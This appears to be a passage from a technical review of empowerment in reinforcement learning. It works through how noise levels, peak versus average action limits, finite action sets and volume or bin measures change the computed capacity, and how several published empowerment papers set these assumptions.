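The length of the time step can change which state ranks first. Suppose the cart with two gears has command noise with a variance of 1 per step in high gear and 0.1 in low gear, a sensor noise of 1, a power of 1 at each step and a horizon of one second. With a single one-second step, empowerment is 0.47 bits in low gear and 0.42 in high gear. With ten steps of a tenth of a second and the same variances per step, it is 0.50 bits in low gear and 0.97 in high gear.

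## Average power, peak limits and finite action sets

Most of the examples so far limit actions with a power budget, which caps their average square. A motor, however, usually has a maximum command, and a digital controller may offer only a short list of commands. These three kinds of limit give different capacities for the same machine, and sometimes different rankings of its states.

With Gaussian noise and a power budget, the best distribution of actions is itself Gaussian, which makes the capacity easy to calculate. But a Gaussian distribution puts no limit on the size of an action. With P = 1, about 5% of actions exceed 2 in size, and one in 16,000 exceeds 4. Salge and colleagues chose the budget for tractability, and after describing the inversion on the pendulum's map, they ask whether Gaussian actions are appropriate. A power budget suits a radio transmitter, whose broadcasting energy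 is limited. They think an interval, such as −4 to +10 metres per second squared, would be more natural for the acceleration of a robot's arm. In 2013, however, they knew of no direct way to compute the capacity under such limits for several actions and several readings with correlated noise.

### The peak-limited channel

The simplest case has one command and one reading with Gaussian noise. Let r be the reach, the largest effect a command can have on the reading in either direction, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The range of commands need not be centred on zero, because adding a constant to every command only adds a constant to every reading. The arm's range of −4 to +10 is therefore equivalent to ±7 around a midpoint of 3.

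In 1971 Joel Smith proved that the best distribution for this channel uses only finitely many commands, even though the motor could deliver any command in the range. *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (Dytso, Yagli and colleagues, 2019) describes the condition behind the proof. It concerns how strongly the readings that follow a command differ from the overall mix of readings. At the optimum, every command in use has a difference equal to the channel's capacity. No other command in the range has a larger difference, since the agent could otherwise gain by using it.

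The amount can equal the capacity at only finitely many commands, because it is an analytic function of the command, which means it is smooth in a very strict sense. If an analytic function equalled the capacity at infinitely many commands within the motor's range, it would equal the capacity at every command, including those beyond the motor's limit. But the amount rises beyond the limit, because stronger commands would produce readings unlike those in the mix.

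When the noise is strong, only the two extreme commands are worth using. Smith proved this for a reach below 0.1. Sharma and Shamai found that it holds up to a reach of about 1.665, and *On the Evolution of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support* (Barletta and Dytso, 2026) reports the exact threshold. Above it, the midpoint is also worth using, and these three commands remain the best choice up to a reach of about 2.91. Barletta and Dytso's computations suggest that the older figure for this second threshold, 2.786, is inaccurate. For a motor that can move a hand by at most one unit each way, full forward and full reverse are the only useful commands if the noise has a standard deviation above 0.60 units. Between 0.34 and 0.60 units, the agent should also sometimes leave the hand where it is.

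The table compares a power budget of r² with a peak limit of r, for unit noise.

| r | Average square at most r² | Size never above r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 1.5 | 0.85 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 2 | 1.16 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 50 | 5.64 bits | 4.60 to 4.66 bits |

For a small reach, the average-power and peak limits give almost the same capacity, as Shannon knew. An agent that chooses only the two extreme actions uses all the allowed power at every moment, and the rare large commands of the Gaussian distribution would add very little. For a large reach, those large commands add about one bit.

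No exact formula covers the peak-limited column beyond the two-command case, but simple bounds come close. Wang, Barletta and Dytso (2025), in *An Improved Lower Bound on Cardinality of Support*, use a pair that one can write with q = 2r/√(2πe), or about r/2.07:

½ log₂(1 + q²) ≤ C ≤ log₂(1 + q).

A more complicated upper bound in *Capacity Bounds for Discrete-Time, Amplitude-Constrained, Additive White Gaussian Noise Channels* (2015) is within 0.1 bits of the capacity at every noise level.

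The choice of commands matters most when there are few useful ones. With a reach of 2, an agent that used every command in the range equally often would convey 0.60 bits. Using only the two extremes gives 0.91 bits, and adding the midpoint about 14% of the time gives the full capacity of 0.94 bits. A programmer who assumes evenly spread commands instead of maximising would therefore underestimate the capacity by about a third.

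### How the number of useful commands grows

As the noise falls, more commands become useful. In numerical solutions, each new command appears at the centre of the range, and Barletta and Dytso have proved that the number of commands can change only there. They have not proved that this number never decreases as the noise falls.

It is also unsettled how fast the number of commands grows with r. Dytso and colleagues proved in 2019 that the number is at least √(1 + q²) and at most about 39r² plus smaller terms. For the 10-unit rail with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, where r is 50, this allows between 25 and about 99,000 commands. The lower bound holds because K commands cannot carry more than log₂ K bits. The researchers conjectured that the true number is proportional to r.

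Abbott and Machta had derived faster growth, proportional to r^(4/3), with a physics-style argument. They treated the commands as a density that can vary along the range. At the ends the density does not depend on the reach, and further in it increases as the cube root of the distance from the nearer end. Integrating the density over the whole range gives the power of 4/3.

Wang (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel*, disproved the linear conjecture by showing that if the number of commands were proportional to r, the readings could not be as evenly distributed as they must be at the optimum. Wang, Barletta and Dytso then raised the lower bound to the order of r√(log r), which leaves the 4/3 law possible but unproved. Wang also warns against trusting the numerical evidence, since each group that ran such experiments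 found a different law. For a large reach, the best distribution differs from its competitors by amounts close to the computer's rounding error.

Barletta and Dytso (2026), in *Support Size of ε-Capacity-Achieving Inputs for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. Every numerical method stops once it is close enough to capacity, and the number of commands it finds depends on how close that is. To come within 1/r of capacity, an agent needs on the order of r√(log r) commands, and a much smaller gap may require more.

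The dispute matters little for empowerment, because the commands in question add almost nothing to the capacity. But the number of distinguishable outcomes, 2^C, grows only in proportion to r. At low noise the best distribution contains more commands than that, and the readings from neighbouring commands overlap heavily, so the number of commands should not be taken as the number of distinguishable outcomes.

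Many motors have a peak limit and a lower average limit, for example because they overheat. Dytso and colleagues proved that the best distribution under both limits still uses finitely many commands. If the average limit is r² or more, it has no effect.

### Shared and separate limits

Suppose a robot has two motors and one reading with unit noise. In the two-motor state, both motors push the hand in the same direction, so the outcome is a₁ + a₂. In the one-motor state, an obstacle blocks the second motor but the first has better leverage, so the outcome is 1.5a₁.

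Under a shared power budget of 1, the gain is 2 in the two-motor state and 2.25 in the one-motor state, so the one-motor state has the higher capacity (½ log₂ 3.25 = 0.85 bits, compared with ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits). If each motor instead has a peak limit of 1, the order reverses, because the two-motor state can move the hand by up to 2 units and the one-motor state by only 1.5. Neither ordering depends on the noise level, because with a single reading the state with the larger gain or the larger reach always has the higher capacity.

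The change from average to peak is not what reverses the order here. The following values cover all four combinations:

| Limit | Two-motor state | One-motor state |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, average: a₁² + a₂² averages at most 1 | 0.79 bits | 0.85 bits |
| Shared, peak: a₁² + a₂² never exceeds 1 | 0.72 bits | 0.76 bits |
| Separate, average: a₁² and a₂² each average at most 1 | 1.16 bits | 0.85 bits |
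| Separate, peak: neither command exceeds 1 in size | 0.94 bits | 0.76 bits |

The one-motor state has higher empowerment than the two-motor state under both shared limits, but lower empowerment under both separate ones. With a shared peak limit, the allowed pairs of commands form a disc. With separate peak limits, they form a square. Its corners, where both motors run at full strength, lie outside the disc and increase empowerment only in the two-motor state.

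A shared limit suits motors that draw on one weak battery, while separate limits suit motors that each have their own maximum. Radio engineers make the same distinction, and according to *The Capacity of Fading Vector Gaussian Channels Under Amplitude Constraints*, a limit on the whole input vector correctly describes a single amplifier that feeds all the antennas. For robots, Salge and colleagues suggest a hard lower and upper limit for each action, which would change two assumptions at once by replacing a shared average limit with separate peak limits.

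Switching from average to peak limits can also reverse the ranking of two states, even if nothing else changes, when the states have different numbers of controllable directions. Suppose two motors have separate limits of 1, and each of two readings has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the first state, each motor moves its own reading by one unit per unit of command. In the second, only one motor works, but it moves its reading by 40 units per unit of command. Under average limits, empowerment is 11.29 bits in the first state and 10.97 in the second. Under peak limits, it is at most 9.31 bits in the first and at least 9.92 in the second. At such low noise, a peak limit lowers empowerment by about one bit per direction, so the first state loses about twice as much as the second.

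### Several motors and several readings

With a single reading, separate peak limits cause no difficulty, because the outcomes fill an interval whose half-width is the sum of the motors' largest effects, and the theory for one command applies. With several readings, the problem that Salge and colleagues described in 2013 has no general solution yet. The difficulty is the combination of peak limits with an arbitrary matrix T. Correlated noise can be removed by whitening, which changes T but not the action limits. *Gaussian Identification in MIMO Channels* (2026) contrasts Telatar's solution for average power with the case of peak limits and general matrices, for which there are only bounds and some conditions that the best distribution must meet.

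Researchers have solved some special cases, such as when the limit is shared and the actions move the readings equally far in every direction. The best actions then lie on a finite number of concentric spheres (circles, for two motors), with all directions equally likely. *The Capacity of the Amplitude-Constrained Vector Gaussian Channel* (2021) gives an algorithm that finds these spheres and the capacity.

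Dytso, Barletta and Kramer (2024), in *On 2×2 MIMO Gaussian Channels with a Small Discrete-Time Peak-Power Constraint*, partly solved the case of two motors and two readings that respond unequally. Under a shared peak limit, the possible outcomes fill an ellipse. If its longer half-axis is below √2 noise standard deviations, the best outcomes all lie on the edge, and there are finitely many of them unless the ellipse is a circle. They also found when the agent should ignore its weaker direction and use only the two ends of the long axis. This condition agrees with the one from water-filling when the ellipse is small, but the two diverge as it grows. For very weak agents, then, a power budget may be a fair substitute for a shared peak limit. They could not reliably compute the distribution for the next case, with four outcomes, because their numerical methods were too unstable.

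Other work approximates the answer. *A Sphere Packing Bound for Vector Gaussian Fading Channels* (2021) derives bounds for several dimensions under peak limits. *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) trains a neural network to find the best distribution. It says that characterising the case with several inputs and outputs mathematically is mostly an open problem.

The shape of the limit matters less when the noise is low and there are as many actions as readings. If the agent can control every direction, T multiplies the volume of any set of actions by the absolute value of T's determinant. States then rank by this value whether the limits are shared or separate, average or peak. With more actions than readings, as in the example with two motors and one reading, the shape can matter at every noise level.

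### Finite action sets

In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) avoid searching over continuous distributions by giving the agent a finite list of commands. With N commands per step there are Nⁿ sequences of n steps, and the program only has to find the best probability for each one. The largest command in the list sets a peak limit. The list also caps empowerment at n log₂ N bits, the most that Nⁿ sequences can carry. The noiseless pendulum, with five pushes and three steps, was at this cap of 6.97 bits in every state.

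When the noise is strong, limiting the agent to a short list of commands does not reduce capacity. Five evenly spaced commands include the two extremes and the midpoint, so with one motor, one step and one reading they achieve the full peak-limited capacity up to a reach of about 2.91. Above a reach of about 10 they certainly fall short, because the peak-limited capacity exceeds log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the most that five commands can convey.

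When the noise is weak, the cap flattens the differences between states. Suppose a motor accepts only two commands, +1 and −1, and moves the reading by one unit in one state and by two units in another:

| Noise standard deviation | One unit | Two units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 bits | 0.49 bits | 0.33 bits |
| 1 | 0.49 bits | 0.91 bits | 0.43 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.91 bits | 0.9999 bits | 0.09 bits |
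| 0.25 | 0.9999 bits | 1.0000 bits | 0.0001 bits |

If the motor accepted every command between −1 and +1, the difference would instead approach one bit as the noise fell, because doubling the reach would double the number of distinguishable outcomes. With a finite list of commands, reducing the noise to measure influence more precisely makes the measure less precise.

Jung and colleagues knew about this saturation, so they add Gaussian noise with a small variance to deterministic simulations. They suggest that the noise can be interpreted as the limited resolution of the actions or sensors.

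Tiny details of the dynamics can determine whether all outcomes differ. Take the ball that follows x(t+1) = λx(t) + a(t), this time without noise, with five possible pushes (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2) and three steps. On a flat table, where λ is 1, the final position is the starting position plus the sum of the pushes. The sum has 13 possible values, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. On a very slight hill, where λ is 1.001, all 125 sequences end in different positions, and empowerment rises to 6.97 bits. These positions form 13 tight clusters, each close to one of the 13 positions on the flat table. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 units merges each cluster into a single outcome, so empowerment is 3.70 bits on both surfaces. If the standard deviation is a ten-millionth of a unit, all 125 positions remain distinguishable, and empowerment on the hill is again 6.97 bits. Adding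 a little noise therefore prevents saturation only if the noise is larger than the gaps between outcomes that the modeller wants to ignore.

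## What published methods assume about noise and action limits

Jung and colleagues applied their method to three simulated machines: a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, a bicycle that falls over unless the rider keeps correcting it, and an acrobot, which is a two-link model of a gymnast hanging from a bar with a motor only at the hips. They chose the noise separately for each machine. It was Gaussian and had the same variance in every reading, with angles in radians and angular velocities in radians per second.

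| Task | Noise variance | Standard deviation for angles | Choices at each step | Steps | Cap on empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 5.7° | Torques of −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 5 newton-metres | 3 | 6.97 bits |
| Bicycle | 0.001 | 1.8° | Shift weight 2 cm left or right, turn the handlebar left or right, do nothing | 3 | 6.97 bits |
| Acrobot | 0.01 | 5.7° | Torques of −1 and +1 newton-metres, or a balancing controller | 5 | 7.92 bits |

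The covariance is the same in every state, so this is sensor noise, even if one interprets it as the limited resolution of the actions. For the pendulum, the noise is small compared with the effects of the actions. In the last step, which lasts 0.2 seconds, two neighbouring torques lead to speeds about 0.5 radians per second apart, or five standard deviations of the noise. The final angles differ by only half a standard deviation. If all five torques are equally likely, the last torque alone gives the speed a variance about 50 times that of the noise. On one of the 2012 pendulum maps, by contrast, the noise outweighed the effect of the actions.

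The program calculates the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities for all action sequences. It measures how much each sequence's outcomes differ from the overall mix of outcomes, shifts probability towards the sequences whose outcomes differ most, and repeats until the capacity stops changing. The difference is an integral over all possible states, which the program estimates from 200 random outcomes per sequence. The sampling error sometimes affected behaviour. The bicycle stayed up from one starting state and fell from its mirror image, but with more samples it could balance from both.

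In a footnote, Jung and colleagues explain that the right amount of noise depends on the horizon and the time step, since too little or too much noise flattens the differences between states. They had no theory for choosing these settings and found them by trial and error, but they do not report results for the values they rejected.

This weakens their main result, that empowerment alone makes the pendulum swing up and balance. They chose the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour. If they chose the noise the same way, that choice built some knowledge of the task into the method.

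The acrobot's action list reflects knowledge of the task more openly. Two torques are enough to swing the acrobot up but not to keep it in a handstand, so the researchers added a balancing controller as a third action. Far from the handstand, this controller reaches its torque limit and duplicates one of the other two actions. That leaves about 32 distinct sequences, which limits empowerment to about 5 bits. Near the handstand, the controller produces intermediate torques, so all 243 sequences can differ and the limit is 7.92 bits. The handstand had the highest empowerment in their run, but they do not report how much of its advantage came from the extra action.

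### Noise from a learned model

In another experiment, Jung and colleagues let the agent learn the pendulum's dynamics as it went along. They trained ten Gaussian processes, one for each combination of action and reading. Each predicts how much its reading will change in one step, and the variance of the prediction takes the place of the noise.

To look three steps ahead, the program passes only the average prediction from each step to the next and ignores its uncertainty. It therefore underestimates the noise in the final reading, because it includes only the uncertainty of the last step. Jung and colleagues consider the error negligible over such a short horizon.

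Because this uncertainty lowers the empowerment of unfamiliar states, an agent that seeks empowerment would avoid the places it knows least about. The researchers therefore correct each value c according to the uncertainty u of the one-step prediction that leads to the state:

corrected value = c + (u − u_min)/(u_max − u_min) × (log₂ Nⁿ − c).

Here Nⁿ is the number of action sequences. A state with the greatest uncertainty gets the cap of 6.97 bits, and a state with a value of 4 bits and an uncertainty halfway between the extremes gets 5.48 bits. The uncertainty u is the sum of the variances of the readings, so for the pendulum it adds rad² to (rad/s)².

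With this method, the agent reached the upright position after about 250 steps and settled into its final behaviour after three episodes of 500 steps. A standard learning algorithm that had an explicit goal and divided the states into a grid needed 23 to 165 episodes, depending on how fine the grid was, but its final performance on that goal was better.

As the agent collects data, its predictions become more certain, so the assumed noise falls and empowerment rises even though the pendulum stays the same. A perfect model of this deterministic pendulum would have no variance, so the measure works only while the model's predictions remain somewhat uncertain or someone adds noise to the model.

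### Learning to guess the action

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided modelling the dynamics at all. They trained a neural network, the decoder, to guess which actions had led from one state to another. An imperfect decoder overestimates the uncertainty about the actions that remains once one sees the outcome, so it gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

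I(A;S′) ≥ h(A) + average of log₂ q(A | s, S′),

where q is the probability density that the decoder assigns to the actions the agent really took.

Most of the paper's tests used discrete actions, and in a two-room world the estimates closely matched exact values. The continuous test simulated a predator chasing the agent, both spheres rolling on a surface with friction. The action was a two-dimensional force. The paper gives neither a noise level nor a force limit for this test, and does not compare the estimates with exact values.

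Mohamed and Rezende knew that the variance of continuous actions could grow without bound, so they limited the entropy of the actions. For Gaussian actions, this is equivalent to a power limit, since an entropy of 2.05 bits always corresponds to a variance of 1. For other distributions, it does not limit how much information the actions can convey. An agent that chooses among a thousand exact, widely spaced forces has a differential entropy of minus infinity but can still convey about 10 bits.

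Their algorithm enforces the limit through a parameter β, for which they give no value. In the simplest channel, S = A + Z with noise variance N, one can work out what a fixed β does. If the actions have variance P and the decoder is the best possible, the next update changes their variance to

P(P + N)/(βN).

With β = 1, which means no limit on entropy, the variance P grows at every update. With a larger β, it stays the same only if P equals (β − 1)N. For N = 1 and β = 2, a variance of 1.1 grows to 1.16 and keeps growing without limit, while a variance of 0.9 shrinks to 0.86 and eventually to zero. A fixed β therefore cannot set the scale of continuous actions by itself. The program must adjust β to keep the entropy at the chosen limit, or impose a maximum force.

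The decoder can also set a scale. In Mohamed and Rezende's appendix, the logarithm of the decoder's standard deviation is the output of a rectifier, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the program follows the printed formula, the standard deviation can never be below 1 in the units of the action. Even a decoder that guesses every force exactly is left with 1.33 bits of uncertainty per component. If each component of the force lies between −1 and 1, its entropy is at most 1 bit, so the bound cannot exceed −0.33 bits per component, although the true value in a noiseless world is infinite. If the same forces were expressed in units 100 times smaller, they would run from −100 to 100 and the bound could reach 6.32 bits per component.

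### Bounded actions and decoder error

Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, returned to modelling the dynamics. Their model predicts a Gaussian distribution of outcomes for each action, and a network supplies the mean and variance of the actions. Variance propagation then estimates the overall distribution of outcomes without sampling. In their pendulum test, empowerment was highest in the upright position. The variance of the outcomes must be non-zero, or the calculation would give infinity, but the paper does not report that variance or any limit on the torque.

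In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of bound as Mohamed and Rezende, but trained the decoder and the distribution of actions together. They limited each action by passing it through tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by the largest action the machine allows. This keeps the torque within a peak limit, however large the network makes the variance.

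The paper's pendulum has no noise. In the printed equations, one newton-metre of torque adds 0.15 radians per second to the speed in a single step, so the states before and after the step determine the torque exactly. The true empowerment is therefore infinite everywhere, and the estimates are finite only because the decoder makes errors. If the decoder recovers the torque with a small Gaussian error, that error has the same effect as actuator noise of the same size. Halving the error adds one bit to the estimate, so a larger or better-trained network would give a higher estimate for the same pendulum.

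The decoder's errors may also have affected the map. Karl and colleagues summed one-step empowerment values along the agent's path and found a peak at the upright position. But one push changes the speed by the same amount at every angle, so with fixed sensor noise, one-step empowerment would be the same in all states except near the simulation's speed limit of 8 radians per second. The peak must come from that limit or from how well the networks perform in different states. A five-step version, in which gravity makes the response depend on the state, also peaked at the top.

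In their other tests, the dynamics were unknown, and a network learned coordinates together with a Gaussian model of how they change. The model's variance for each coordinate serves as the noise. This variance scales with the coordinate, so the choice of scale does not affect the information. But it combines real randomness with the model's errors, as in a Gaussian process.

One of these tests had four balls in a box, each with 40 laser readings of the distance to its surroundings. After training, the balls stayed away from the walls and closer to one another than balls moving at random. The researchers explain that being close to another ball raises empowerment because the same movement changes the readings more. A ball could thus increase its empowerment by going where its readings were more sensitive to its actions, without gaining any strength or freedom of movement.

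### A learned channel with unit noise

Zhao and colleagues apply water-filling with unit noise to a learned matrix. They use learned coordinates only for camera images and the one-legged hopper. For the pendulum and other simple systems, they use the raw readings, so unit noise on the pendulum again means one radian in angle and one radian per second in angular velocity. They do not report the power budget.

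Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted and actual final states. The remaining error is the part of the outcome that the linear channel does not explain, so it could have been used to set the noise level. But the capacity formula assumes a noise variance of 1, regardless of how accurate the predictions are. If the predictions are off by 0.1 units and the actions produce a variance of 1, unit noise gives a capacity of 0.50 bits, while using the remaining error as the noise would give 3.33 bits.

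In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the absolute size of the empowerment values affects the agent's choice. The agent had to cross from one half of a box to the other through either a narrow tunnel close to the goal or a wider one further away. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal plus β times its empowerment, where β here is a weight chosen by the programmer. With a larger β, the agent preferred the longer, safer route. Assuming less noise would also raise the empowerment term, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the noise level and the power budget. Zhao and colleagues varied β but did not report results for different noise levels.

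### Small noise on the final state

Chung and colleagues add "a small amount of noise" to the final state but don't give its covariance or the power budget, though they say their code is public. Shah and colleagues let the modeller choose which parts of the final state the sensor measures. Leaving out a coordinate has the same effect as assuming infinite noise on it.

Chung and colleagues' objective is ½ ln|Σ|, where |Σ| is the determinant of the final state's covariance matrix. It has no separate term for the noise. As in Daubt and Redder's method, this omission is harmless when the noise is the same in every state, which appears to be the case in Chung and colleagues' experiments.

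If the noise differs between states, the formula rewards noise. One example comes from Belikov, whose research agenda recommends adding noise to observations or actions without suggesting how much. Belikov also proposes giving simulated agents a limited supply of energy and making their motors noisy when it runs low. Empowerment would then fall, and the agent would have a reason to recharge. Suppose the actions produce a variance of 1, and the noise variance is 0.01 with a full battery and 4 with a nearly empty one:

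| Battery | Noise variance | Empowerment | ½ ln\|Σ\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.01 | 3.33 bits | 0.005 |
| Nearly empty | 4 | 0.16 bits | 0.80 |

An agent that maximised empowerment would recharge, but one that maximised ½ ln|Σ| would run its battery down. A learned model whose variance is larger in unfamiliar states would cause the same error. Subtracting half the log determinant of the noise covariance would correct both.

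The size of the noise still matters when a constant term is left out, because the noise is part of Σ and affects how water-filling divides the budget. This could matter for the hopper, which settled in a crouch because crouching scored higher than standing straight, possibly because slightly bending a straight leg hardly changes the body's height, whereas bending or stretching a crouched leg does. The crouch would then offer an extra direction of control, which matters more when the noise is low. The paper doesn't test whether standing straight would score higher than crouching with more noise.

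Zhao and colleagues' hopper, by contrast, balanced in what they describe as a standing position. The two studies used different methods to estimate empowerment and choose actions, and neither reports its ratio of power to noise, so it is unclear which difference explains the two postures.

Chung and colleagues report that their method is very sensitive to its settings, especially the horizon, and that a longer horizon does not always improve control. With fixed noise on the final state, lengthening the horizon also changes the signal-to-noise ratio, because the effects of early actions have more time to grow or die away. Some of the sensitivity to the horizon may therefore be sensitivity to the assumed noise.

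### How often researchers report and vary the noise

The following table compares the settings in these six papers.

| Paper | Source of the noise | Size of the noise | Limit on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, known dynamics | Added to the final state | Variance of 0.01 or 0.001 | Finite list |
| Jung and colleagues, learned dynamics | Uncertainty of the model | Learned | Finite list |
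| Mohamed and Rezende, continuous test | None stated; decoder variance | Learned | Entropy limit, value not given |
| Karl and colleagues (2015) | Gaussian model of the dynamics | Not given | None stated |
| Karl and colleagues (2017), pendulum | None; decoder error | Depends on training | Peak limit |
| Karl and colleagues (2017), other tests | Variance of the learned model | Learned | Peak limit |
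| Zhao and colleagues | Added to the final state or its learned coordinates | Variance of 1 | Power budget, value not given |
| Chung and colleagues | Added to the final state | "Small", value not given | Power budget, value not given |

Only Jung and colleagues report both a noise variance and the allowed actions in enough detail for others to reproduce their values. None of the six papers shows how its results change with the noise level, although several vary other settings, such as the horizon, the weight on empowerment or the method of choosing actions. In their pendulum study, Salge and colleagues did vary the power budget, which in the linear model is equivalent to varying the noise, and found the inversion that way.

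Six papers are too few to describe the whole field. Without the missing tests, we don't know how wide a range of noise levels would produce the reported behaviour, but their absence is not evidence that the behaviour is fragile. For the linear methods, these tests would take little extra computation. If the noise has the same shape at every level, a researcher can calculate the gains once for each state and repeat only the water-filling with different values of P/N. With a decoder or a learned model, the researcher would first have to add noise of a known size, because otherwise the quality of the training determines the noise level.

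## Measures that replace noise with volume, bins or distance

Several researchers have tried to avoid assuming a noise level by measuring a quantity that stays finite in a noiseless system. Their measures still need a scale, which may be a unit of volume, a bin width, an error bound or a definition of distance.

### The volume of the reachable set

Daubt and Redder designed their measure, C-STEP, for robots whose simulated dynamics have no noise. They define the empowerment of such a robot as the largest possible differential entropy of its final state, which is the logarithm of the volume of the reachable set. Only collision-free paths count, so a nearby wall lowers the value.

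To justify the definition, they add Gaussian noise W with a standard deviation of ε to the outcome g(s, A) of action A in state s. The capacity is then

C = max h(g(s, A) + W) − log₂(ε√(2πe)).

The last term is the same in every state, so Daubt and Redder drop it and conclude that the ranking does not depend on the noise. But the first term in their appendix, h(g(s, A)), is the entropy of the outcome without noise. The correct term includes the noise W, which adds more entropy to a thin reachable set than to a compact one. Their conclusion therefore holds only in the limit of small noise.

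Suppose a robot in a narrow passage can reach any point of a strip 10 units long and 0.1 units wide, while in a small room it can reach any point of a square 1.5 units on each side. The areas are 1 and 2.25, so the room scores higher by volume. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, the room also has the higher capacity, at 17.0 bits to the passage's 15.8. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the order reverses, because the passage has a capacity of at least 4.7 bits and the room at most 4.5. In each comparison the noise is the same in both states, as Daubt and Redder's argument requires.

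### States with fewer controllable dimensions

A line has no area, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. On a two-dimensional map, a robot that can move anywhere along a 10-metre track therefore scores minus infinity, the same as a robot on a one-centimetre track. The robot arm's state A, in which the hand moves only along a diagonal, would rank below state B no matter how far the hand could travel.

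The problem can also affect every state at once. Daubt and Redder's theorem uses volume in the full state space. If the state includes anything the robot cannot influence, such as a clock, every reachable set is flat in that direction, so every state's value is minus infinity. Adding a clock would not change ordinary empowerment. Their program avoids this problem by using only the final positions. The starting speed still matters because it affects where the robot can go, but control over the final speed no longer counts.

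One could instead measure each reachable set in its own number of dimensions, using length for a track and area for a floor. But comparing a length with an area requires a unit:

| Unit of length | Track of 10 metres | Floor of 2 by 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.32 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 1 decimetre | 6.64 bits | 8.64 bits |

The track and the floor tie when the unit is 40 centimetres, because 25 lengths of that size fit on the track and 25 squares with sides of that length fit on the floor. The unit replaces the effective resolution. By the small-noise formula, a unit of 40 centimetres corresponds to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 centimetres.

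### Nonlinear coordinates

If all the reachable sets are full-dimensional, a linear change of coordinates preserves their ranking, but a nonlinear change may not. Suppose a robot measures its distance from a radio beacon. From one state it can reach any distance between 1 and 3 metres, and from another any distance between 10 and 15 metres. Measured in metres, these ranges have lengths of 2 and 5, which gives 1.00 and 2.32 bits, so the more distant state scores higher.

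Another programmer might use the strength of the beacon's signal in decibels. If the signal weakens with the square of the distance, the same ranges span 9.5 and 3.5 decibels. This gives 3.25 and 1.82 bits, so the state closer to the beacon now scores higher.

Ordinary empowerment would not change under a change of coordinates if the programmer converted the noise too. A log-volume has no noise term to convert, so choosing coordinates implicitly assumes a noise model. Measuring distance in metres amounts to assuming equal noise at all distances, while measuring it in decibels amounts to assuming noise proportional to distance. Metres are a natural choice for a drone's position, but there is no obvious choice for coordinates that a neural network has learned.

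### The safety coefficient in C-STEP

Daubt and Redder use their measure to train robots to reach a target without collisions. At each moment, the robot receives the reward

r = r_d × log(c × volume),

where r_d rises towards 1 as the robot approaches the target, and c is a "safety coefficient" that the programmer chooses. The logarithm is zero when the volume equals 1/c, so c sets a unit of volume. (The paper says that a positive average reward indicates a volume greater than c, but by its own formula the threshold is 1/c.) A programmer who switched from metres to decimetres would have to divide c by 1,000 to keep the same reward in three dimensions.

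On its own, log(c × volume) ranks states in the same order for every c. Multiplying it by r_d changes this. Suppose one place is close to the target, with r_d = 0.8 and a reachable volume of 1.5 cubic metres, and another is further away, with r_d = 0.4 and a volume of 4 cubic metres. Using natural logarithms, the rewards are:

| c | Close to the target | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.17 | 1.48 |
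| 1 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | 0.28 |

When c = 10, the place close to the target has the higher reward, but at the smaller values of c the place with the larger volume does. Where the volume is below 1/c, moving towards the target without increasing the volume makes the reward more negative.

In the main test, a simulated drone had to fly past an obstacle whose width and position varied. To estimate the volume, the program simulated 150 possible paths of one second each. After training, Daubt and Redder tested each version of the drone on 100 maps:

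| Training reward | Zero reward at a volume of | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_d alone | – | 82% | 6.56 seconds |
| c = 10 | 0.1 | 89% | 6.91 seconds |
| c = 1 | 1 | 92% | 7.77 seconds |
| c = 0.5 | 2 | 99% | 7.63 seconds |

The drone trained with c = 0.5 also spent 86% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than the one trained on r_d alone. With 100 maps, chance could explain the gap between 82% and 89%, but is unlikely to explain the gap between 82% and 99%. Daubt and Redder leave significance tests and comparisons with other safety methods to future work.

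The results suggest that reachable volume is a useful signal for avoiding collisions and that the choice of unit matters. Lowering c further might not help, because if the reward were negative almost everywhere, the drone could lose least by crashing early, since a collision ends the episode.

### Bins

Dividing the range of each reading into bins also gives a finite value. Two outcomes then count as different only if they fall into different bins, and the discrete theory applies. The bin width sets the resolution, and the modeller also has to choose the bin boundaries.

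Rounding an agent's position can create differences in empowerment that don't come from the system itself. Salge and colleagues' survey gives the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, while the program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, the agent can step left to 1.3, which rounds to 1, or right to 1.7, which rounds to 2, so it has one bit of empowerment. From 1.0, it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has none. The line is the same in both places. If the program rounded down instead, the agent would have one bit at 1.0 and none at 1.5.

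In this example, bins narrower than 0.4 would remove the artefact, since the two outcomes would always fall into different bins. But in a deterministic system, very narrow bins raise the empowerment of all states to the cap set by the number of action sequences.

If the system is noisy, narrow bins also require many samples. Suppose 125 action sequences have no effect, and the program simulates each once. If random disturbances put all 125 results into different bins, the program will report 6.97 bits of empowerment, although the true value is zero.

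Bins of unequal width can spread the samples more evenly. According to the survey, the modeller must then use the same bins for every state. Bins recomputed for each state would divide a reachable range of one centimetre into as many parts as a range of one metre, so the two states would score about the same.

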